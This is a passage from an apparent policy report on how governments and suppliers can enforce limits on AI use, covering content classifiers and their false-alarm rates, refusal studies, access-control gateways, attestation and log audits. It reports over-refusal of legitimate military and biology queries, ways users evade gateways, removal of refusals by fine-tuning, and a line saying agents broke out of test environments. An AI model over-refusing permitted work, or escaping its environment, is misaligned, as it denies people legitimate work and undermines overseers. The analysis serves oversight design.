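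Stricter proposals have not become law. A bill that Senator Edward Markey, Representative Ted Lieu and others introduced in 2023 would have barred using federal money to launch a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system that lacks meaningful human control. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would have stopped law enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying personal data that they would otherwise need a court order to get. It passed the House in April 2024 but not the Senate. More recently, Arms Control Today reported that a Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, which would take effect only if Congress enacts them.

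The data bill did not mention AI models, but it could limit surveillance more than a clause in a supplier's contract. An analyst who uses a model to profile Americans needs data about them, and data brokers sell a great deal of it. If Congress made those purchases illegal, every contract that allows any lawful use would immediately permit less, including those whose suppliers never asked for a limit.

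## Checking requests and outputs for forbidden uses

Courts, contracting officers and legislators can act on a forbidden use only after someone notices it, but a technical check can act on the first request. A supplier can train the model to refuse forbidden requests, run a content classifier (a separate program that flags or blocks requests or answers that look forbidden), and monitor accounts over time. All three methods rely on what users type or on records of their activity, but a use restriction usually depends on why someone is asking.

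### What each control can see

Late in a model's training, developers teach it to refuse certain kinds of request by showing it curated examples of safe behaviour or rewarding the answers they prefer. The refusals are then part of the model, so they are still there when an agency runs it on its own servers. But the model has only the current conversation and any instructions from the operator to work from. If a caseworker asks it to rank forty names, it has no information about whether she asked for the same thing last week or what she will do with the list.

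A content classifier runs outside the model. One classifier can read the request before the model receives it, and another can read the answer as the model writes it. Each gives the text a score, and the operator chooses the score above which the system blocks the text or alerts someone. The operator can adjust a classifier without retraining the model, so a rule about a use that nobody foresaw at purchase is easier to add to the classifier than to the model. However, someone has to run the classifier on every request. A supplier that hosts its own assistant can do this, but a developer whose model runs inside an integrator's platform on a classified network may not be able to.

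Account monitoring tracks what an account does over days or weeks, including how many requests it sends, what kinds of files it attaches, and how often a classifier flags it. A single request to sort forty names looks like office work, but the same request every Monday with forty new names suggests a new use case. Monitoring depends on stored records, and it works poorly when an integrator sends all its users' requests through one account, because the developer then sees them as coming from one customer.

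### One request, two purposes

A police officer might paste three weeks of phone location records into an assistant and type "summarise this person's movements", either to find a missing hiker or to follow a former partner. The request and a good answer to it would be the same in both cases, so checking them alone would not reveal the officer's purpose. Other ordinary requests have the same problem.

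| Request | Permitted purpose | Forbidden purpose | What tells them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise this person's movements | Finding a missing hiker | Following a former partner | Whether there is an open case and legal authority |
| List everyone in this file who complained more than once | Auditing how the office answers complaints | Choosing whom to dismiss | Who gets the list and what they do with it |
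| Name the organisers of this march from these posts | Contacting them about road closures | Tracking protesters | Which office is asking |

A supplier could probably tell the two purposes in the last row apart, because it knows which body holds the account. In the first row, both users might be officers at the same station, with the same software and the same right to open phone records. An officer could state a reason in the request, but a classifier cannot check whether the reason is true.

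The text of a request or output is enough to identify violations of some bans, such as the one on AI-generated child sexual abuse material, but most of the restrictions on governments depend on what someone does with the output.

### Why most alarms are false

Even a classifier that reads well will produce mostly false alarms if forbidden requests are rare. The following numbers are invented for illustration. A government's staff send an assistant one million requests a day, of which 100 are forbidden. A classifier catches 90% of the forbidden requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of the permitted ones. It therefore raises 90 true alarms, and 0.5% of the other 999,900 requests gives about 5,000 false ones:

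90 ÷ (90 + 5,000) ≈ 1.8%

Fewer than 2% of alarms are correct. If the agency instead checks only the 10,000 requests from accounts linked to case records, and all 100 forbidden requests are among them, the classifier's error rates stay the same, but it raises fewer false alarms because it checks only 9,900 permitted requests.

| | All requests | Accounts linked to case records |
|---|---|---|
| Requests checked | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
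| Forbidden requests among them | 100 | 100 |
| True alarms | 90 | 90 |
| False alarms | about 5,000 | about 50 |
| Share of alarms that are right | under 2% | about 65% |
| Staff time at three minutes an alarm | about 250 hours a day | about 7 hours a day |

Catching more of the forbidden requests would barely raise the share of alarms that are right. If the classifier in the first column caught all 100, about 2% of its alarms would be right. For half of them to be right, it would have to flag only about one permitted request in 11,000, instead of the current one in 200. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites Chouldechova's 2017 proof that, for any classifier, a fixed equation relates the share of alarms that are right to the two error rates and the base rate, which here is how common misuse is. A supplier that cannot lower the error rates any further can raise that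 share only by looking where misuse is more common.

Checking only accounts linked to case records would miss forbidden requests from other accounts. If 40 of the 100 forbidden requests came from those other accounts, the classifier would catch 54 of the remaining 60. In total, 46 forbidden requests would go through, and only about half of the alarms would be correct.

Governments also have to deal with false positives when they screen people. The EU screens air passengers' booking records for possible criminals, and officers then manually check the people the system flags. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025) used a survey to estimate that passengers would consider a false-positive rate of up to 12.7% justified for air travel. This is a measure of public tolerance, not the system's actual performance, but a system with that rate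 would require about 140,000 manual checks a day across the EU. Airport officers can question a flagged passenger, while someone reviewing a flagged chat request may have only the text that triggered the alarm.

### Error rates on specialist material

The invented classifier wrongly flags 0.5% of permitted requests, whatever their source. Real classifiers make more mistakes on some material than on others. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes filters that Anthropic built to stop people from getting dangerous help from its models. They wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, and 26.05% of those in GPQA, a much harder set for specialists. The filters therefore wrongly flag far more of the questions that a working chemist is likely to ask.

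The same could happen with casework. Staff who handle benefit files routinely write about eligibility, income and suspected fraud, and most of those requests are permitted. If the hypothetical classifier wrongly flagged 26% of the 10,000 requests from accounts linked to case records, it would raise about 2,600 false alarms, and only about 3% of its alarms would be right. No published test appears to have measured the false-alarm rate for benefits work, so this example shows only that the 65% may not hold there.

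Anthropic's researchers found that larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of protection. They concluded that the high rate was mainly due to the classifiers' limited capability, which should improve with better models. That conclusion is reasonable for chemistry, where a more capable classifier can tell a textbook question from a dangerous one. It does not apply to the officer with the phone records, because the missing fact is not in the text.

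Refusals also differ between models from the same supplier. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested three of Anthropic's models on biological sequences, both toxins and harmless ones.

| Model | Refused toxins | Refused harmless sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 6.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |

Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 refused toxins at similar rates, but Sonnet 5 refused harmless sequences nearly six times as often. Haiku 4.5 never declined to assess a sequence, and it rejected only one, a harmless sequence that its output described as containing invalid codes. An agency that switched between these models would change what its staff could do, even if its contract stayed the same. The study also cautions against taking a refusal to mean that a sequence is dangerous, because a model may decline to engage with a subject without assessing the particular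 request.

How strict a check should be depends on what happens when it raises an alarm. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* makes this point about other screening tools: when a flag only prompts a second look, missed cases may matter most, but when a flag leads to someone's detention, false positives do. Similarly, a check that only alerts a privacy officer can tolerate many more false alarms than a filter that stops a caseworker from finishing a payment letter.

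### Refusals of military questions

Soldiers have legitimate reasons to ask about weapons, ambushes and terrorist tactics, which developers train civilian models to avoid. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) tested how often models refuse such questions. US Army veterans, led by one with 20 years in the Special Forces, wrote 221 queries without help from AI. They aimed for realistic, common questions that a model might treat as unsafe. The researchers put the queries to 31 public and three military models and flagged answers containing phrases typical of refusals. Another model then judged whether each flagged answer was a refusal, an evasion or an admission of ignorance.

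Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had the highest refusal rate, at 98.2%. The rate was 95.2% for GPT-5.2 and 45.1% for Claude 4.5 Opus. Among the public models, DeepSeek R1 answered the most, at 66.7%. Turning on Grok 4.1 Fast's reasoning step, which a buyer might treat as only a speed setting, doubled its refusal rate from 41.6% to 83.3%.

In the same study, Claude 4.5 Sonnet refused 33.5% of the queries and returned blank responses to another 12.8%. FitzGerald and colleagues think that filters outside the model probably produced the blanks. They counted blanks separately from refusals because an operator can change a filter much more easily than a model's behaviour. Tuning a model for military work did not by itself remove its refusals. EdgeRunner 20B, a military model built on OpenAI's open gpt-oss-20b, refused 96.7% of the queries, compared with 97.0% for the original.

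These rates do not reflect ordinary use, because the veterans chose queries they expected models to refuse. All 34 models refused less often when the researchers tried 1,500 AI-written variations on the same queries. FitzGerald and colleagues work for EdgeRunner AI, which makes the military models in the test and benefits if civilian ones look unusable. Because all the queries were meant to be legitimate, the results cannot show whether a model that refuses more of them also stops more forbidden uses.

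Models rarely refused in a second test. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gave 21 models 519 multiple-choice questions based on US military rules on the law of war, the use of force and professional ethics. No model refused more than 1.7% of them, or about nine questions. GPT-5 Mini, which took both tests, refused 94.7% of the veterans' queries but at most 1.7% of these questions.

The questions account for most of the difference. Johns and colleagues asked what the rules require, offered three answers, and removed violent material by hand so keywords would not trigger safety filters. The few remaining refusals clustered around terms such as "engage" and "hostile intent", which are routine in military orders. Johns and colleagues also counted any reply other than A, B or C as a refusal, so even the 1.7% refusal rate may be slightly too high.

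The two tests suggest that models respond strongly to the subject and wording of a request, which are poor guides to whether a use is allowed. A soldier who asks how insurgents hide roadside bombs may be refused even though she wants to find them. A personnel officer's polite request for a ranking of staff to dismiss may be for a forbidden use but contains no alarming words.

### OpenAI's safeguards on classified networks

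OpenAI has said more than its competitors about how it would enforce limits on military use. According to its February 2026 statement on the agreement with the Department of War, OpenAI uses a combination of measures:

- The department reaches the models only through the cloud, and OpenAI does not install them on edge devices, meaning hardware in the field such as a drone.
- OpenAI runs what it calls the safety stack, including classifiers that it can update, and has "full discretion" over it.
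- It will not supply models without safety training or with the guardrails off.
- OpenAI engineers with security clearances help the government, and cleared safety researchers are "in the loop".

OpenAI says that this lets it "independently verify" that the department does not cross its red lines on mass domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. It criticises other laboratories for relying mainly on usage policies. The criticism is fair up to a point, since a supplier can stop a request if it runs the servers but not if it holds only a signed policy.

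The statement gives no error rates and does not explain what happens after a classifier flags a request. "In the loop" could mean that researchers read flagged requests or that they advise on the system's design. It is also hard to tell from text alone whether a use crosses the red lines. One request about one person does not show that surveillance is "mass", so detecting it would also require monitoring across many requests. A decision becomes both high-stakes and automated when an official acts on the model's answer without considering it, which happens after the answer has left OpenAI's servers.

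OpenAI is most confident about weapons. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device, which the agreement rules out. This is right for a drone that has lost contact with its base, but less convincing for one with a working data link, because a model on a distant server could in principle choose the drone's targets. The cloud-only rule would make that slower and easier for OpenAI to notice, but not impossible.

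### When a safeguard blocks a lawful use

The same agreement lets the department use the system "for all lawful purposes". OpenAI's classifier might block a request that government lawyers consider lawful, and Tillipman asks which provision would then prevail. The published terms do not settle this. The permission is subject to "well-established safety and oversight protocols", and OpenAI could argue that these include its safety stack. The same sentence also refers to "operational requirements", and the department could argue that these include a commander's need for a result.

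Hegseth's January memo favours the department, since it asks for models free of usage-policy limits on lawful military work. Sam Altman's remarks to his staff, which Tillipman quotes, suggest that OpenAI has no contractual veto. He told them "You do not get to make operational decisions", and hoped that good models would keep the government willing to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them". Tillipman still thinks the safety stack may be the most meaningful protection in the deal, because it can prevent a use, whereas a contract claim comes months later.

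Since then, the D.C. Circuit has held that Anthropic denied the government a function by training Claude to refuse some tasks. That reasoning seems to apply at least as well to a filter that OpenAI runs on its own servers to block military requests. OpenAI's legal position may therefore depend less on the terms of its agreement than on whether the department objects.

If forbidden requests are rare and the classifier blocks whatever it flags, nearly everything it blocks will be permitted work, and commanders will have good reason to complain. OpenAI could reduce this conflict by having its classifiers alert staff instead of blocking requests. False alarms would then not interrupt the department's work. But the model would already have answered any forbidden request the classifier caught, and OpenAI could only complain under the contract.

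### Who may read the alarm

Someone usually has to read a flagged request to find out whether it is a forbidden use. Government requests can contain medical histories, informants' names or plans for a raid, so an agency has good reason to keep a supplier's staff from reading them. But that also keeps the staff from finding out that a caseworker has started using the model to rank people.

GSA's March 2026 draft clause for civilian contracts favored the agencies. It required "eyes off" handling of government data, meaning a supplier's staff could read the data only when necessary to run the service or deal with an incident. The supplier had to justify any access and record it in a log the government could see. The clause also limited the supplier's use of the data to performing the contract, providing support, and other purposes the contracting officer approved in writing, and it did not list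 enforcing the supplier's own usage policy as a permitted purpose.

A classifier could still have run under this rule, because software reading a request is not human review. The difficulty would have come when people needed to check the 5,000 alarms. A supplier might have argued that a forbidden use was an "incident". The draft gave this argument some support, because for incident reporting it adopted the definition in federal information-security law, which includes violations of "acceptable use policies". But that phrase most naturally means the agency's own rules for its computers. The supplier could perhaps have looked into a breach if the benefits agency had a policy against ranking recipients, but probably not if only the supplier's terms forbade it.

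The June draft was more specific. According to the law firm PilieroMazza, it replaced the general "eyes off" standard with detailed controls:

- The system had to take in data and generate answers without human review in normal operation.
- Encryption had to make the data unreadable to the supplier's personnel.
- The supplier could monitor the system only in ways that did not expose the data.
- Its audit logs had to track activity without displaying the data.

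In *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), lawyers at another firm, still called these "eyes off" requirements, and in substance they were.

Under that draft, a supplier could have seen that one account at the benefits agency attached 400 files every Monday, but it could not have opened them to learn that they were case files. The draft also required suppliers to store data only when reasonably necessary to perform the contract, which would have shortened the history available for monitoring. According to Wiley's *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause*, it also barred suppliers from passing government data to anyone the contract did not authorise. A supplier that hired another company to run its classifiers would have had to bring that company under the clause.

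Contractors doubted they could comply. In August the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) objected that integrators cannot stop commercial model providers from reviewing content by hand. A small company that cannot negotiate its model provider's terms has to accept the provider's monitoring, so human review that might reveal a forbidden use could also put the company in breach.

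The final clause lets companies that provide hosting, technical support, security, maintenance and similar services access government data "only to the extent necessary" to perform the contract, as Will reports. Whether that covers checking for misuse is debatable. A supplier could argue that it does, because the contract allows only certain uses and checking for others is part of performing it. The agency could reply that such checks aren't necessary, because the assistant can draft letters just as well without them.

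GSA also added a definition that affects account monitoring more directly. Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* summarises "Government Usage Context" as records that exist because the government used the model and that reveal how the government works, or support a material inference about its nonpublic activities, workloads, priorities or methods. Records can meet this test together even if no single one does. The definition fairly describes the records that account monitoring produces. A count of requests per day may be harmless, but a chart showing that one office sends long lists of names before each round of reviews reveals a method.

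Microsoft confirmed parts of the reporting on Unit 8200 from its own business records, without opening the customer's files. If a supplier to a US civilian agency tried the same, some of those records might now count as information about the government that it must protect. The clause seems to exclude purely technical data, such as processing times, from this protection, but a supplier could learn little about a ranking from such data.

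On classified networks, OpenAI relies on staff with security clearances, who can read a suspicious request without causing a leak but cannot discuss it freely. An engineer who saw the department tracking protesters could not tell a journalist, and might be unable to give the details to OpenAI colleagues who lacked the right clearance, including those who decide whether to end the contract.

The agency has no such difficulty with its own data. It can read its employees' requests, subject to its privacy rules. GSA's March draft would also have required suppliers to provide any tools they had for agencies to detect and reject personal information. Such a filter might have stopped the first pasted case file in the benefits office without anyone judging why the caseworker wanted it. But it would also have stopped many of the letters, which need the recipient's name and address. The agency could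 instead run the classifier itself and check only the accounts used to open case files, because it has the records linking accounts to cases, which a supplier usually lacks.

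## Tying access, data and tools to an approved purpose

Access control determines who may use which data and tools. Unlike a classifier that evaluates the text of a request, it can use facts missing from that text, such as the user's job, the source of the files and whether anyone has approved the task. For example, a caseworker who wants an assistant to rank forty benefit recipients has to get their files from the agency's records, and the agency can control which records it releases.

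### Purpose-based and attribute-based access control

Ordinary access control determines which users may do what to which data. A privacy promise such as "we use your address to send your payments" specifies a purpose rather than a user. Byun, Bertino and Li (2005) proposed making purpose part of the access check in *Purpose Based Access Control of Complex Data for Privacy Protection*. Byun and Li set out the full rules in *Purpose Based Access Control for Privacy Protection in Relational Database Systems*.

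In Byun and Li's system, each piece of data carries its intended purposes, which consist of a list of allowed purposes and a list of prohibited ones. Each query carries an access purpose, the reason the user wants the data. Purposes form a tree that runs from general to specific, and a prohibition overrides a permission. The database releases the data only for purposes in this set:

(allowed purposes and everything below them) − (prohibited purposes and everything above or below them)

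Suppose the benefits agency's tree starts with casework, which divides into correspondence and eligibility. Correspondence divides into decision letters and reminders, and eligibility into routine reviews and fraud checks. The agency labels recipients' income as allowed for casework but prohibited for fraud checks. The allowance covers all seven purposes, but the prohibition removes fraud checks and the two purposes above them, eligibility and casework. Income can then be used only for correspondence, decision letters, reminders and routine reviews. Because casework is removed, nobody can get around the ban on fraud checks by declaring that broader purpose.

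The system still has to find out the purpose of a query, and Byun and Li consider three ways to do this. Users can state the purpose, which "requires complete trust on the users". The organisation can register a purpose for each application, but this fails for complex applications that read data for several purposes, and a general-purpose assistant is an extreme case. The system can also infer the purpose from the user's department, the application and the time of day, but this is hard to do both accurately and efficiently. Byun and Li let users state the purpose and then check that their role permits it. In one of their examples, only marketing staff whose job is to send service updates may declare service updates as their purpose, and only between nine and five.

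*Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a more general method. In attribute-based access control, a system checks attributes of the user, the data, the requested operation and sometimes the surrounding conditions against a policy. The caseworker's role, a file's label and today's date are all attributes. Purpose can be one too, but it is harder to verify, because the agency can look up her role and the label in its own records, while its only evidence of her purpose may be what she says.

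Byun and Li's check either allows or denies access. Kabir, Wang and Bertino (2011), in *A conditional purpose-based access control model with dynamic roles*, add a middle category of purposes for which users may have the data only under certain conditions. A control on a chat assistant can similarly refer doubtful requests to a person.

### A gateway for a general-purpose assistant

These ideas can be combined in a gateway, a program that every request must pass through before reaching the assistant. The version below is illustrative and does not describe any agency's system.

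The gateway depends on a register of approved use cases. Each entry lists the roles that may use it, the permitted and prohibited data labels, the number of people one request may concern, the permitted tools, the impact finding, the official who approved it and an expiry date. Each request carries the user, the user's role, the use case the user has selected, the labels on the attached data and the tools the assistant would need. The gateway then works through these steps:

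1. Take the user's identity and role from the login, not from the request.
2. Look up the selected use case. If the register has no such entry, deny the request and offer a form for proposing one.
3. If the approval has expired or an official has suspended it, deny.
4. If the entry does not list the user's role, deny.
5. Check the data. If any label is prohibited, deny. If a label is on neither list, or the data concern too many people, escalate.
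6. Check each tool in the same way.
7. If nothing has failed, allow the request and give the assistant only the data and tools in the entry.
8. Whatever the outcome, record the request's details, the decision and the version of the policy in a log that the user's team cannot edit.

Escalating a request means holding it until an official outside the team decides whether to refuse it, widen the entry or create a new entry. A new entry needs its own impact finding.

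Suppose the benefits agency has one entry, for letters to recipients. Caseworkers may use the assistant with recipients' names, addresses, income and household details, because the letters explain why a payment has changed. Each request may concern only one person, and the assistant gets no tools. The entry expires after a year.

| What the caseworker asks for | Use case she selects | Result |
|---|---|---|
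| A letter explaining a lower payment | Letters | Allowed |
| A ranking of 40 recipients by doubtful eligibility | Letters | Escalated at step 5, because the data concern more than one person |
| The same ranking | "Eligibility ranking" | Denied at step 2, with a form to propose the use |
| A score from 0 to 10 for one recipient, repeated 40 times | Letters | Allowed each time |

At step 5, the gateway stops the ranking without detecting that it is one. The request for a letter involves forty people, which is enough to bring in an official who knows the rules before the first review letter goes out. A US civilian agency would then have to designate the ranking as high-impact or rebut the presumption in writing. In the EU, once the high-risk rules apply, the official would probably have to refuse, because the assistant would not be in the EU database.

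The gateway cannot make the designation itself. If the official approves every escalation within seconds, the agency gains a record and little else.

Scores requested one at a time are harder to stop, because each request satisfies the entry and the caseworker can build the ranking in a spreadsheet. A stricter limit wouldn't help, since a letter also concerns one person. Only a comparison of her requests over time would show that she had sent forty files to the assistant and written no letters.

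The gateway also can't detect a change in use that comes only from staff relying more on the output. If the agency had an entry for summarising case files, a caseworker who stopped reading the files would send the same requests as before. The agency may catch this when the entry expires, because the official renewing it can ask what staff now do with the summaries.

### Who holds the switch

A gateway has to sit between the user and the model, and the location of the model determines who can put one there.

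| Where the model runs | Who can see requests | Who can change or stop the model |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's cloud | The supplier, as far as the contract and encryption allow | The supplier; the agency can cut off its own access |
| Government cloud or integrator's platform | The agency and the platform's operator | The agency and the platform's operator |
| Weights installed on an isolated network | The agency | The agency |

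The Anthropic litigation produced unusually detailed public evidence about a model in classified use. According to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic has very little control over the model. The Pentagon gets Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security users, through other companies' platforms. Anthropic cannot see the prompts, and it cannot "access, alter, or shut down" a model once it is deployed. To update the model, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the department and the cloud providers test before approving it for operations. The court described Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon as "a purely contractual limit".

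Claude Gov has a monitor that scores prompts for risk and records the scores. But the monitor cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot read the scores. The scores could restrain a use only if someone on the government's side reviewed them.

Much of this comes from a declaration by Anthropic's head of public sector, and Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit the same thing, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic has good reason to stress that it has no access, because it was accused of being able to sabotage its model. But the government did not rebut the declaration, and it backed away from its earlier argument that Anthropic had a back door.

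If the reports are right, two other suppliers, OpenAI and Google, have given the department quite different control over their safety filters. OpenAI runs and updates its own classifiers for the department, and says its remedy is to terminate the contract if the government breaks the terms. *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (Axios, 2026) relays a report from The Information that Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, objected that the company "can't veto usage".

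Customers can also cut off access to a model themselves, as several US agencies did in February and March 2026. After President Trump's order to stop using Anthropic's products, the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude immediately. The Department of Homeland Security ordered firewall blocks, and the Treasury's systems no longer offered Claude by the end of the following week. Classified systems took much longer. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days to comply, until about 1 September. On 10 September Under Secretary Emil Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other suppliers and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Reports cited in October that the military was still struggling to remove Claude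 suggest he may have been optimistic.

All these controls block a supplier entirely, so an agency that blocked Claude could no longer use it for the letters or for anything more worrying. With a register of uses, an official could suspend the ranking and let the work on letters continue, as M-25-21 allows.

A gateway outside the model also keeps working when an agency changes supplier. Michael told reporters that the Pentagon's reliance on a single model had been a mistake and that it now wanted several. Removing Claude from the Pentagon's systems also removed any refusals that Anthropic had trained into it, but limits enforced by the agency's own gateway would apply to the replacement from its first day.

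A supplier could also use the same register to justify loosening a safeguard. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. If a gateway could show a supplier that a request came from an approved disease-control use, the supplier could relax a filter for those staff and keep it for everyone else.

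Someone also has to decide on the requests that the gateway escalates. Michael stated in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders told the department in December 2025 that it would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. He treated this as a demand for a role in operational decisions. This is only one side's account of a meeting, but the practical objection is sound, because a commander in the middle of an attack cannot wait for a software company to call back. A military gateway would need someone on duty inside the command, who would then report to the people making the requests.

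### What hardware attestation can prove

If an agency claims that every request goes through the gateway, remote attestation lets its supplier or an auditor check part of that claim without access to the machine. Remote attestation uses a trusted execution environment, an area of a processor that the rest of the computer cannot read or alter.

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, used this method to prove that a particular safety filter had checked an AI agent's answer. It relies on hashes, short codes computed from a file that change if anyone alters the file. The proof works as follows:

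1. When the filter program loads, the environment computes a hash of it, *m*.
2. The program takes the request *x*, produces the answer *r* and computes a hash of the two together, *d* = Hash(*x*, *r*).
3. The environment signs *m* and *d* with a key that the program's owner cannot extract.
4. The recipient checks the signature, compares *m* with the hash of the published program, and recomputes *d* from the request and the answer.

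Jin and colleagues simulated cheating by changing a line of the filter's code in 10 tests, a byte of the signed document in 100 and the answer itself in another 100, and the checks detected every change. Running in the protected environment made the filters and answers 25% to 38% slower. The server cost 19.2 cents an hour, about 18 times as much as the small ordinary server they compared it with. Running it continuously for a year would cost only about $1,700, though the cost of one test server is weak evidence of what a whole department would pay.

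A valid proof shows that the filter ran, but the filter can still misjudge messages. In the same study, only 59% of the messages that one content filter flagged as unsafe were unsafe, and it caught 54% of all unsafe messages. Jin and colleagues warn developers not to present proof that a filter ran as proof of safety.

For the benefits agency, attestation could show an auditor which version of the gateway and its policy handled a request, but not why the caseworker made it. If she selected "letters" as the purpose but wanted a ranking, the signed record would contain the false entry. The proofs also cover only requests that went through the gateway, so an auditor could have a valid proof for every one of those and still miss any number of requests that bypassed it.

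Proving which model produced an answer is harder. In Jin and colleagues' test, the protected program called GPT-5.1 through an outside service, so the hardware measured the filter but not the model. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) points out that an operator can prove a model's version only by measuring the model file, which not all deployments do. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) judges that the attestation of workloads on AI chips still needs research before regulators could depend on it.

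The outsider must also trust whoever makes or runs the hardware. In *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), which proposes attestation for software that helps assess grant applications, the strength of the evidence depends partly on trust in the hardware vendor. Jin and colleagues' design ran on Amazon's cloud and relies on Amazon to measure the code honestly and protect the signing keys. An auditor checking a benefits office can probably accept that, but the assurance would be weaker if the body under scrutiny also controlled the cloud.

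### False declarations and copied data

Byun and Li's role check stops a user from declaring a purpose that her job doesn't include. It doesn't stop her from declaring one purpose and pursuing another when her job includes both, as with a caseworker who writes to recipients and also reviews them.

A better check requires something the agency can look up instead of a stated reason. When the police officer asks for a summary of someone's movements, the gateway could require an open case number and confirm that the phone number belongs to that case. An officer following a former partner would then need a real case that includes the partner's number. He could add the number to an unrelated case, but that would leave an entry under his name in a second system, where a supervisor could find it. This only works for tasks that staff already organise into cases. An intelligence analyst exploring a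 large set of records may have no case to cite.

Pressure from managers can make declarations less honest. One official with access to GenAI.mil told Vincent that staff may not bring in a piece of work unless they have run it through AI at least once. If the register does not list their task, staff under such an order have a reason to select the nearest entry that lets the work through.

Copying is a more basic weakness. Byun and Li explicitly left the flow of information out of their model, which controls only the release of data. The agency can label a single cell in a database, but the label is lost when a caseworker pastes the contents into a chat window. The benefits agency could connect its case system directly to the gateway, so that files arrive with their labels, and disable pasting for accounts that can open case files. The gateway could also give each answer the labels of the data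 that went into it. Even so, a caseworker could read a list from one screen and type it into another.

A stricter gateway makes the alternatives more attractive. Another official told Vincent that Claude, on a personal subscription at home, did in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official did not say whether any government data was entered into Claude.

### Agents that choose their own tools

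Checking a request once is enough if the assistant only writes text, but an AI agent can take steps that the request didn't mention. For example, a caseworker might select the right use case and tell an agent to "clear Monday's letters". The agent might then search the case database, write a short program to sort the recipients, and open reviews for the first ten.

The gateway therefore has to check every tool call against the same labels and limits as the original request. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) argues that, besides attesting that an agent runs on verified hardware, someone must verify what it is authorised to do, which tools it can call and which classes of data it can reach. In the benefits agency, the agent would get only what the letters entry allows, even if the caseworker who started it could open reviews herself. If the agent tried to search the database, the gateway would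 hold the call at step 6.

The gateway must keep the tools' passwords from the agent and make calls on its behalf, so that an agent that tries another route has no password to use. Agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of their test environments in the summer of 2026, so the design should not depend on the agent's cooperation.

Some government systems currently avoid the problem by offering fewer features. An official told Vincent in September that other software could not connect to GenAI.mil and that users could not build agents on it. The Pentagon's GenAI.mil task force had been training sailors to build AI agents in July, so that limit may already be disappearing in some places. Where it remains, a person has to move each answer from the assistant into the next system, and can decide not to.

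### Open-weight models and agencies that run their own gateway

An office that downloads an open-weight model can run it without a supplier and fine-tune it to remove refusals. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) surveyed 20 ways of governing AI models while they are in use and found that fine-tuning removes the controls inside a model, but controls on the platform around it can survive.

This is a reason for the benefits agency to put its strictest checks on the data. A model on an office laptop can rank recipients only if it gets their files. If the case system releases files only to the gateway, the laptop model can use only what staff copy by hand. This protection doesn't work when an analyst uses data from outside the agency, such as location records bought from a broker or public social media posts.

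The hardest case is an agency that runs the gateway meant to restrain it. Its officials can add an entry called "eligibility ranking", record it as not high-impact and renew it every year, and the gateway will enforce that decision. They can also exempt an account, or switch the gateway off for an urgent project. Ansari found no mechanism adequate against a highly capable state that deploys the model itself. The study's ratings of mechanisms are largely one researcher's judgement. A second person re-rated seven of the 20 for readiness and agreed exactly on five, which is reasonable support for a survey of this kind but doesn't test the finding about states. That finding is still hard to dispute, because whoever owns the computers, the model and the logs can change all of them.

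People in a benefits office have different interests. The caseworker wants to finish her files, her manager wants the backlog cleared, and the compliance official doesn't want to explain an unlawful ranking to a court. The agency could use these differences by requiring two signatures for any change to the register, one from outside the office that would gain from it, and by sending a copy of each log entry to another body as soon as the gateway writes it. These measures would stop one team from starting an unapproved use unnoticed, but they wouldn't restrain a department whose leaders all wanted it.

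### Log review by inspectors general

An inspector general is well suited to receive those copies, since the office belongs to the department but doesn't run its programmes. For the log to be reliable, the agency must make deletions detectable, for instance by including in each entry a hash of the previous one, so that removing an entry leaves the next with a hash that doesn't match. *AI Identity* (2026) describes tamper-evident logs that can span several organisations and record an agent's actions, the authority people delegate to it and the credentials it uses.

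An inspector doesn't have to read everything. In the invented example of the 10,000 daily requests from accounts linked to case records, 100 were forbidden, or 1%. If the inspector reads 300 of the 10,000 at random, the chance that at least one is forbidden is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

Reviewing the 300 sampled requests at three minutes each takes 15 hours. If the 300 were drawn from all one million requests, the sample would include a forbidden one only about 3% of the time, so reviewers need the log to record which requests involved case files.

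The inspector would still have to recognise a forbidden request, and a score for one recipient might look like part of a letter. But the inspector can compare the log with what the agency did next. Suppose a caseworker sent 40 files to the assistant on a Monday under "letters", wrote no letters, and on Tuesday opened reviews of the ten recipients with the highest scores. From the answers in the log and the dates in the case system, the inspector could see that she had ranked the recipients, without having to guess her intent. No supplier can make this comparison, and it catches scores that the gateway allowed one at a time.

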